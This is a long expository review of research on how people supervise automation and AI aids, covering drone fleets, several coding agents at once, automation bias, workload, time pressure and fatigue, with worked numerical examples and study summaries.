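A person who supervises several systems must divide their attention among them, so they can miss more faults without being complacent. For example, if they glance briefly at one system every five seconds, checking each in turn, and a fault is visible for ten seconds, they will catch every fault with two systems, half with four and a quarter with eight.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested 96 people who each watched three automated displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each person worked under both low and high workload, so the comparison doesn't rely on separate experiments. People detected fewer of the automation's failures when the workload was high. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which is unsurprising because a false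 alarm directs attention to something.

Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally between the three displays. Someone trying to catch as many failures as possible would have spent more time on the display that failed most. Detection also changed little with reliability, as in the 1992 report. The study had no fully manual condition, so high workload may have made the job harder with or without automation. It also did not vary the number of displays.

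Engineers who design drone fleets approach the question of number by calculating how many machines one person can serve. A standard measure is called fan-out:

FO = AT / IT

AT is the average time between one drone's needs for its operator's attention, and IT is the average time the operator then spends on it, including time to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, gives figures for a worked example. The operator had to launch each drone after charging about every 526 seconds, which took 5 seconds of attention. In a seven-minute session, each drone also had an average of 0.4 GPS failures, which took 38 seconds each, and 0.4 route changes, which took 51 seconds each. A drone therefore needed about 25 seconds of attention (IT) every 263 seconds (AT), so one person could serve about ten drones.

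But fan-out counts only the occasions when a drone is known to need help. If the operator also had to spend five seconds every minute checking each drone for failures that had not triggered an alert, the same calculation would give five drones instead of ten. Setting the size of a fleet by fan-out alone therefore leaves the operator no time for these checks.

The formula also assumes that two drones never need the operator at the same time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* added the time that drones spend waiting while the operator deals with another drone, reorients, or fails to realize that a drone needs attention. The predicted number of drones per operator then fell by up to 67%, and the main cause of delay was that operators had lost track of the situation. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), on the remote control of automated vehicles, raises the related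 problem of who looks after the other vehicles while the operator drives one. For N vehicles, this could take up to N − 1 extra people.

Software developers now face a similar problem with coding agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organization who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight usually ran three. The most each developer had run at one time was typically between three and eight, though one had also delegated small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The developers reported failing to notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and losing track of which agent was doing what.

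Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents working continuously would generate text roughly 20 to 25 times as fast as their supervisor could read it, so the supervisor has to choose what to check.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with that choice, with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of programming work) 63% faster and, on average, supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They also found that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

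The result concerns speed, effort and confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' mistakes the developers caught. There is little direct evidence on how detection changes with the number of agents. An experiment could test this by planting the same faults in the agents' work and randomly assigning developers to supervise one, two or four agents. It would need to keep the amount of work per agent constant and record both what the developers opened and what they understood.

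Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about their use of AI. Axios reported in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) that those most at risk of mental fatigue were using several AI tools or overseeing several agents. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. Some respondents said they were making more small mistakes. These results are self-reported, and the workers overseeing several agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with.

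Faster work can also leave less time to check each piece. If a developer completes 63% more tickets in an hour but spends the same total time checking them, each ticket gets 39% less checking time. Whether that matters depends on how much of the earlier checking found errors.

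## Mental workload and the acceptance of wrong advice

People can miss a drifting gauge because they were looking elsewhere, but those who accept a wrong diagnosis or obey a false drug alert have seen the advice. Their mistake is in how they checked or weighed it. A heavy workload might also make this kind of mistake more common, but "workload" can mean the number of tasks a person has at once, the difficulty of the decision, or the difficulty of checking the advice.

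A hospital pharmacist might use software that recommends doses and links each one to the relevant page of a drug reference. If the pharmacist also has to answer the phone, task load rises, but the doses are no harder to work out or check. If the next patient has a rare condition, the right dose is harder to work out unaided, but checking the recommendation still means opening one page. If an update then removes the links, checking becomes harder, while the number of tasks and the difficulty of working out a dose stay the same.

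A ringing phone and a missing link both make advice harder to check. A harder decision also makes the person less likely to be right without the aid. Suppose the pharmacist alone gets 95% of ordinary doses and 60% of rare ones right, while the software gets 90% and 80%. If there is no time to check, the pharmacist should trust their own judgement on ordinary doses and follow the software on rare ones, even though the software is wrong twice as often on rare doses as on ordinary ones. The pharmacist would then accept more wrong advice on rare doses, but make fewer errors than they would by relying on their own judgement.

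### Bias in people with only one task

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. The 1993 flight experiments support this, because people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure.

Lyell and Coiera tested the idea against a wider range of studies. They searched nine databases for work from 1983 to 2015, found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They included only studies in which people made errors while using automation, could have verified its output and could have done the task by hand. For each task, they noted whether people had other work to do and rated how complex it was to verify the automation.

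Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation was complex to verify. A person can check a gauge by comparing a pointer with a mark, but to check a diagnosis they may have to find several readings, remember them and work out whether they fit together. Lyell and Coiera therefore proposed that automation bias depends on cognitive load, the mental effort that work demands, whether it comes from one complicated check or several simple tasks together. This would explain why people in the 1993 experiments missed many failures only when they had competing tasks, whereas people using diagnostic aids showed automation bias even in a single task.

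The proposal is plausible, but it came from sorting studies that were already complete, and monitoring and diagnosis differ in other ways. For example, a diagnostic aid supplies an answer that the person can adopt, while a monitoring system is mostly silent. Diagnoses that are hard to verify are often also hard to make without help.

Bailey and Scerbo provide more direct evidence. They found that people monitor worse when the displays take more thought. According to Lyell and colleagues, the easier displays in the experiments were gauges with the danger zones marked, and the harder ones showed raw numbers whose critical values participants had to remember. But the finding concerns missed failures, so we can't tell from it whether people accept more bad recommendations when these are hard to check.

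### More tasks at once

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, tested whether busier people accept more recommendations from software. A 2004 paper on deception detection by Biros, Daly and Gunsch appears to report the same experiment. Forty officers and cadets used a simulator for training weapons directors, who guide fighter aircraft from a radar plane. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept the software's recommendations, either one by one or all together from a menu.

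Half the participants had a high task load, with about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with. Separately, half read beforehand that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. Daly recorded the share of recommendations that each group accepted:

| | Low task load | High task load |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 84% |
| Warned of an attack | 42% | 62% |

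Task load made almost no difference to people who had no reason to doubt the software. Among those who had been warned about it, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of its recommendations. The two warned groups trusted the software about equally, with the busier group rating it 3.4 on a six-point scale and the less busy group 3.5. The busier group seems to have had similar doubts but acted on them less often.

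Daly concluded that task load moderates the relation between trust and use, but he compared the groups in pairs instead of testing the interaction directly. Based on his figures, the effect of load was 18 points larger with the warning than without it, a difference just short of significance (standard error about 9, p = 0.055).

His measure is a bigger problem for studying wrong advice, because it counts every accepted recommendation, good or bad. Accepting a recommendation also took fewer clicks, so some people may have used the menu because they couldn't direct so many aircraft by hand. The experiment therefore suggests that a high task load can increase reliance, but not that it increases overreliance.

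McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) came closer to measuring overreliance. They gave younger and older adults two tasks at once, at three levels of workload, with an aid that was right 70% of the time. At the highest level, younger adults followed the aid's alerts more often, even when doing so was a mistake. Older adults also performed worse as the workload rose, but they did not follow the aid more. They already followed it at a fairly high rate, which may have left less room for an increase.

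### Harder decisions

In 2014, Goddard and colleagues tested whether difficulty alone makes people accept wrong advice more often, even when they have no other task. General practitioners said which drugs they would prescribe for invented patients, in cases that a panel of practitioners had graded by difficulty. According to Lyell and colleagues, the doctors' unaided accuracy differed significantly between medium and difficult cases, but difficulty had no effect on how often they accepted wrong advice (commission errors).

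Lyell and colleagues' own prescribing experiment produced a similar result for commission errors, which meant leaving out a safe drug because of a false alarm. The simple scenarios contained three drugs and three other facts about the patient, and the complex ones eight drugs and nine other facts.

| Students who left out the safe drug | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
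| After a false alarm | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

A false alarm raised the error rate by about 66 percentage points in simple scenarios, 54 with an interruption and 52 in complex ones. The harm from bad advice was therefore no greater in complex scenarios than in simple ones. It was, if anything, smaller, mainly because students working without alerts left out the safe drug more often in complex scenarios (p = 0.007). Errors after a false alarm were also slightly less common in complex scenarios, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

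The complex scenarios made the whole prescription harder to check, but they may have barely affected how hard it was to check a false alarm. With no alert, students had to search eight drugs instead of three to find the dangerous one. But a false alarm named one drug, and students could see from that drug's reference page that the alarm was wrong, however many other drugs were on the list.

Another complication is that aids may be less accurate on hard cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of advice on steering ships, deliberately built in this pattern. The researchers graded each decision's difficulty by how close two ships would come if nobody steered. The smaller the distance, the harder it was to tell which way to turn, and the more often the aid was wrong. In a design like this, people could accept more wrong recommendations in total on hard decisions just because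 they receive more of them. Testing whether difficulty affects their judgement requires comparing the share of wrong recommendations they accept at each level of difficulty.

Researchers who measure reliance on AI often leave out task difficulty, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The review also cites evidence that people without expertise rely too heavily on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex.

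People can also become less willing to follow advice when it takes more effort to process, according to earlier research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). The paper predicts that this burden will fall mainly on users who consider themselves experts, because they repeatedly have to decide whether to give up a confident opinion. Users who feel less expert may turn to the AI to save effort. If both predictions are right, a more demanding task could make novices accept more advice and experts accept less, and an experiment that averaged the two groups might find no effect.

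### Less checking for each item

The prescribing software also recorded when students opened the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these records to study verification directly, excluding the interrupted scenarios. When students used the reference, they spent 33.6% of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones.

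The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds when simple and 5 minutes 25 seconds when complex, so that comes to roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight. The time per drug would have fallen from about 18 seconds to 8. Yet students were not significantly less likely to open the relevant page in complex scenarios, for either the dangerous drug or the false alarm. They seem to have saved effort mostly by reading less about each drug.

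Alerts also reduced checking, as we would expect from automation bias. Students spent 34% of their time reading when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were right. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also considered whether complexity changed the effect of alerts, but their final statistical model did not include that interaction. As far as their data show, complex scenarios reduced checking about equally with and without alerts.

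Less reading did not lead to more errors, which is puzzling. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce automation bias. Alternatively, many of the checks may have been ineffective. Of the students who opened the page contradicting a false alarm, 45.9% still obeyed the alarm, so reading for a few seconds less may have made little difference.

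The students also had no deadline and no other work to do. They could take twice as long over a complex scenario, whereas Daly's participants had to keep up with the attacking aircraft. This may be why a heavier load increased reliance in his experiment, but complexity did not make the students accept more false alarms in the prescribing experiment.

### Reported workload and errors

In a 2018 analysis of the prescribing experiment, summarized in their later paper, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined how much cognitive load the students experienced. Students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, so the manipulation had some effect. However, those who missed a dangerous drug had experienced less load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for commission errors.

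Checking takes effort, so someone who skips the check may find the job easier and also make the error. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera interpret the result similarly, as a sign that students who missed the errors put less mental effort into the task. The result therefore does not show that demanding work protects people from automation bias.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the correlation can be. A job takes 40 units of effort on a quiet day and 50 on a busy day, and checking the aid's advice adds 20. On each kind of day, 100 people receive wrong advice, and everyone who doesn't check it accepts it.

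| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| People who check | 80 | 40 |
| Their effort | 60 | 70 |
| People who accept the wrong advice | 20 | 60 |
| Their effort | 40 | 50 |

A high workload triples the number of errors. Yet across both days, people who accept the wrong advice report less effort on average (47.5 units) than those who check it (63.3 units). From these ratings alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that a low workload causes errors.

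Workload ratings can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study of how well people take over a task from automation, found that participants who reported a higher workload were less accurate afterwards. This held when the automation had been doing more of the work, but an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues had not found it. The workload may have impaired participants' performance, but people who are worse at a task are also likely to find it more demanding. Randomly assigning people to a light or heavy load avoids both problems, as long as researchers compare error rates between the assigned groups, not between people who felt more or less busy.

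## Time pressure and reliance on advice

A person with only one task can still be short of time. Time pressure means having less time than one needs to do the task with full checking, and a ratio expresses how severe it is:

Time pressure = time needed / time available

A person is under time pressure when the ratio of time needed to time available is above 1. For example, in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) first had people do an essay task without a time limit, which took 20 minutes on average. The main experiment gave some people 10 minutes and others 30, so the average ratios were 2 and 0.67. Someone who needs only nine minutes is not under pressure with a ten-minute limit, even if most people are.

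The time needed includes the time for checking, so a time limit can leave enough time to do a task but too little to check the advice. Suppose an airport screener takes four seconds to look over an X-ray and three more to check an aid's advice about it. With a limit of five seconds, the ratio of time needed to time available is 1.4, although the screener still has time to give an answer.

Time pressure also takes different forms. A screener with five seconds per bag cannot use time saved on an easy bag to examine a harder one. A radiologist with 40 scans to finish by the end of the afternoon can save time on easy scans and spend it on hard ones. A doctor treating a patient who is losing blood may have no fixed deadline, but delay does harm and new evidence keeps arriving while the doctor decides.

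People who are short of time might check advice less, give it more weight, or work faster on everything. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) describe similar ways of coping with hurried decisions in general: speeding up, concentrating on the more important information and ignoring some of the rest.

Different responses to time pressure produce different errors. People who check less will miss more of the aid's mistakes, while people who give the advice more weight will move towards it even after seeing the same evidence. People who simply work faster will make more errors with or without an aid, so an unaided comparison group matters here too. A record of what people looked at can show whether they checked less.

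Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people uncover simulated X-rays with the mouse to record what they looked at. When a bag contained no target, people under high time pressure uncovered less of it before deciding. Time pressure also made them more likely to miss dangerous items, even with an automated aid. This is good evidence that people search less when hurried, though searching a bag is not quite the same as checking an aid's advice about it.

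### When following the aid is the better choice

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases. Someone working alone is right in 95% of cases with ample time and 75% when rushed, and is as accurate on the cases the aid gets wrong as on the others. Over 100 cases, they would make these errors on average:

| | Errors in the 90 cases the aid gets right | Errors in the 10 cases the aid gets wrong | Total |
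|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, ample time | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Alone, rushed | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Always following the aid | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With ample time, this person does better alone than by always following the aid. In a hurry, they make 25 errors alone but only 10 if they always follow the aid. Those 10 errors are the cases the aid gets wrong, and the rushed person working alone would get only 2.5 of them wrong on average. Following the aid is still better unless errors in those ten cases do more than three times as much harm as errors in the others.

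Suppose the person works alone when there is time and follows the aid only when short of time. A researcher would find that time pressure increased reliance, raised errors on wrong advice from 0.5 to 10, and reduced total accuracy from 95% to 90%. Following the aid was still better than resisting it, because working alone under time pressure would have reduced accuracy to 75%.

Each experiment therefore raises three separate questions: whether reliance rose, whether people made more errors when the advice was wrong, and whether overall accuracy fell.

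A deadline for the whole batch allows a better strategy, which a strict limit on each case rules out. If the person has time to work carefully on 40 cases and follows the aid on the other 60, they will make two errors in the 40 and six in the 60, eight in total.

### Drones, luggage and missiles

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and how much time people had. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

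The arithmetic predicts this. If the aid in the example were right only 60% of the time, following it would produce 40 errors, and a rushed person would do better alone. Rice and colleagues suggested time pressure as a possible way to stop people from neglecting highly reliable aids. But overall performance doesn't show how many of a reliable aid's few mistakes people accepted, and that number could rise even as total errors fall.

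*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), suggests that time pressure may make people rely more on a poor AI aid but not on a good one, the reverse of what would be ideal. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people were biased against the advice of the 60% AI. Time pressure reduced this bias but did not make them rely more on the 80% AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

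Van Rossum also fitted a model in which a person starts somewhere between two answers and gathers evidence until they reach one. Advice mainly shifted the starting point. This fits the idea that people weigh advice differently, not only that they gather less evidence. Leaning against an AI that is usually right makes little sense, so time pressure may have removed a mistake in this case.

Time pressure did not have the same benefit in two experiments from Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (2020). Participants screened X-rays of luggage with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. Each person had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image. In the second, it gave its advice afterwards, and the person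 then made the final decision.

In the experiment where the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time limit made performance worse whether or not people had an aid. In the experiment where the advice came afterward, the shorter limit harmed only the people without an aid. Because these were separate experiments, other differences between the groups could have contributed to the different results.

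Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they would often have done better by deferring to it more. Later researchers have cited these experiments as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short, in contrast to the drone study.

Boussemart and colleagues tested a different kind of reliance, in which the aid helped only when asked. Participants planned a strike by matching missiles to missions, either by hand or by calling up an automatic plan. The automatic plan always met the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, but was usually not the best possible. Of the 18 people recruited, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 16 provided usable data.

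Each person worked through two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds of more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor the common sequences of actions people used to solve the problem differed significantly between the two scenarios.

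Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to time pressure. They showed that people behaved similarly in the two scenarios for the first three and a half minutes, which makes a difference in difficulty unlikely. But the new orders also made people plan twice, which gave them more occasions to ask for help. A fairer comparison would give another group the same new orders and plenty of time to carry them out.

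The experiment also can't show whether people accepted more bad advice, because calling up the automatic plan doesn't mean following it. For example, the person with the best result under time pressure called up the plan and then reassigned a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Time pressure may therefore reduce the use of an aid that people have to remember to consult, even if it increases reliance on advice already on the screen.

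### Tumour estimates by pathology experts

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an estimate from a real AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

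The earlier paper *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of participants and the same error counts. A third paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives the same reliance averages as the earlier paper. The three papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence about time pressure.

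Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's:

Weight on advice = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's advice and F is the final estimate. If the initial estimate is 40%, the AI's advice is 60% and the final estimate is 50%, the weight is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

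The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 2024 paper reports these averages as 0.49 and 0.55. A separate statistical model predicted people's final estimates from their initial estimates and the AI's. Its coefficient for the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

So reliance seems to have risen a little, but the measure counts any change from the initial estimate as a response to the advice, even a change away from it. If the person in the example had ended at 30% instead of 50%, the formula would give 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, although they had moved away from the AI's estimate. People also vary from one day to another when they estimate the same image. Hurried initial estimates were less accurate, so they may have differed more from the later ones regardless of the AI's advice, which could explain part of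 the increase.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often the AI misled people, using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA test requires. They counted cases in which the person's initial estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the person's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition.

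Time pressure could have had an effect even though the counts were identical. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the person was already wrong, so the share among cases where the AI could have misled someone must have been higher. Some experts might also have crossed the threshold on a second look without any advice, and the study had no group that made both estimates alone.

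The misled final estimates were off from the truth by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without the countdown and 27.8 in the 19 cases with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though they did not test the difference in severity statistically. Treating the cases as independent gives a difference of 8.4 points with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

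Total accuracy barely changed. The table shows the average distance from the true percentage over all the images:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Hurried experts with the AI were closer to the truth, on average, than unhurried experts without it. Practice may have contributed to this difference, because everyone used the AI in the second round. The countdown seems to have reduced accuracy less when people had the AI, as in the worked example, but the interaction was far from significant (p = 0.46).

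A countdown for each image is also unlike most pathologists' working day. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, so a pathologist can spend longer on a doubtful one.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used a task more like working through a batch of cases. People recruited online played doctors to sick aliens and treated as many as they could in 20 minutes. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules and had to work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

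An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its recommendation straight away, and others had to give their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but they could keep working. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

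However, people who had worked against the clock kept up their faster pace after the time pressure ended. An experiment that tests the same people with and without time pressure, as the luggage and pathology studies did, may therefore understate its effect. Hurried habits might also last beyond a busy period at work.

Swaroop and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either with the clocks throughout or without them.

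| | Average score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that people in a hurry accept more bad advice. But time pressure lowered their average score by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without the AI. As in the worked example, following the AI more often meant accepting more of its errors but avoiding many others.

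The AI's larger benefit under time pressure is uncertain because few people worked without it. The two falls in score differ by 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07. Swaroop and colleagues also did not report how often people without the AI chose the same bad medicines. If time pressure makes people choose them more often even without the AI, some of the rise in overreliance would be due to haste.

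People also worked faster than the timers required. Those who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle, although the timer allowed 60. A visible timer may make people hurry more than the work requires. If so, removing it could let them check more without changing the deadline.

### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is a common way to reduce overreliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure who answered first had an overreliance rate of 44%, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice first (p = 0.04). Answering first also added 14 seconds per puzzle, and the two groups' average scores were similar.

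At those speeds, a person who sees the advice first can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answers before seeing it can treat about 22 and score about 17. But the person who sees the advice first would also accept about seven bad recommendations, compared with four. Seeing the advice first is better if untreated patients do badly and an inferior medicine does little harm, but answering first may be better if a wrong medicine can kill.

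Whether to show advice immediately or after a first answer may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the group that overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first. The other group scored about the same either way and was quicker with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs testing on new participants.

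When people answer before seeing the advice, time pressure can instead make them accept less of it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects.

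People generally kept their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of more time before the first answer depended on the task. More time therefore does not always reduce reliance on the AI. Someone who already has an answer needs time to compare it with the advice and may need to be persuaded that the advice is better.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes research with the order reversed, in which people saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start. Those with more time were better able to move away from the prediction when it was wrong. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that both results occur because people start from whichever answer they have first, their own or the AI's, and are less likely to leave it under time pressure.

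On this account, asking people to answer before they see the advice protects them from bad advice but may also keep them from using good advice. The rushed person in the worked example would make 25 errors by sticking to their first answers and ten by adopting the aid's. If an aid is much better than a hurried person, the person needs either to see its advice early or to have enough time to reconsider.

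The luggage experiments do not contradict this, although late advice worked better there. The limit of 4.5 or 9 seconds applied to inspecting the X-ray, so people may still have had time to consider the advice afterwards.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* also proposed giving people more time when the AI is less confident. This could improve on the batch strategy in the worked example, in which the person worked carefully on 40 of 100 cases and made eight errors in total. Suppose six of the aid's ten mistakes were among the 40 cases it was least confident about. Working carefully on those 40 would leave two errors there and four among the other 60, for a total of six. The gain depends on the aid tending to be less confident when it is wrong.

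Zhi and colleagues found that the best time for help also depends on the deadline in longer reasoning tasks. They asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted town, decide whether the council should accept the polluter's offer, and write an essay defending the decision. People could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

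Among people given ten minutes, those who had the chatbot only at the start scored 3.80 on average, those who had it throughout scored 3.49, and those without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who began without the chatbot wrote better essays. The interaction between time and access was significant (p < 0.001). More time greatly improved the essays of people who began without the chatbot but did little for those who had it from the start.

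Like the worked example, this finding shows that the same help can be worth using in a hurry and less useful with ample time. But we can't learn much about overreliance from it, because the chatbot didn't misrepresent any of the documents in the researchers' tests. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people without it, which could make it harder to notice any mistake the chatbot made.

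### Emergencies

In an emergency, a doctor may decide before a decision aid has enough information to advise. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six health systems. Each clinician decided whether the injured children in 12 recorded cases, based on real patients, needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to finish answering.

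In three cases, participants had no aid. In another three, a display summarized the patient's injuries and vital signs as the recording described them. In the other six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment at the end of the recording. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong.

Clinicians had 1.8 times the odds of making a correct decision with the summary and recommendations as with no aid (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). The recommendations may not account for all of this improvement. In cases with recommendations, 64% of the answers that clinicians settled on during the recording, before the recommendations appeared, were correct, compared with 55% when they had only the summary and 56% when they had no aid. The 64% excludes clinicians who later changed their minds, but there were too few of them to explain the whole gap.

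In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Wrong recommendations had little opportunity to mislead. The clinician switched to the wrong answer after seeing one in only two of the 102 decisions that came with a wrong recommendation. In another six, the clinician had not yet answered when the wrong recommendation appeared, and then answered incorrectly.

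Clinicians more often neglected correct recommendations. After seeing a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times but kept a wrong answer 51 times. This fits the idea that hurried people stay with their first answer, but it doesn't prove that the hurry was responsible, because no group had unlimited time. These clinicians were also trained to make such decisions themselves, and some said they ignored the recommendations because they did not trust the system.

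An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians before they had decided, but the aid would have less information and would probably be wrong more often. Suppose the rushed person in the worked example follows the aid whenever its advice arrives in time. If the advice is right 90% of the time but arrives in time for only two-thirds of decisions, the person would be right 85% of the time. Advice that arrived in time for every decision would have to be right more than 85% of the time to do better, although somewhat lower accuracy could be enough if it also led to faster treatment.

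## Sleep loss, time on task and long shifts

In the most direct experiment on whether fatigue makes people depend more on an automated aid, people who had been awake all night followed wrong advice less often than people who had slept. However, *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review of sources of bias in medical AI, states that fatigue worsens automation complacency.

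"Fatigue" covers several conditions. Sleep loss means sleeping less than one needs, over one night or many. The body clock makes people less alert in the early hours of the morning, even if they have slept well. Time on task is how long someone has been doing the same thing, and attention to a dull task can fall within half an hour. Shift length is the number of hours at work.

Fatigue can come from the time of day, lost sleep or a long time on one task, and each can occur without the others. A nurse who sleeps all day and starts work at midnight will be at her body clock's low point by 4 a.m., though she has lost no sleep. A father who was up with a baby until six and starts work at ten has lost sleep, but his body clock's low point has passed. A guard who has watched the same screens since lunch may be well rested and still notice less than he did at first.

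A finding about one kind of fatigue may not apply to another, because they have different remedies. A short break can restore attention to a dull task, but it can't replace a night's sleep. Different kinds of fatigue can also make each other worse. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which sleep loss harmed performance about three times as much during the body clock's night as during its day. It also found that sleep loss did less harm to complex work than to simple tasks such as reacting to a signal. Results from people watching for a light may therefore not hold for people making a diagnosis.

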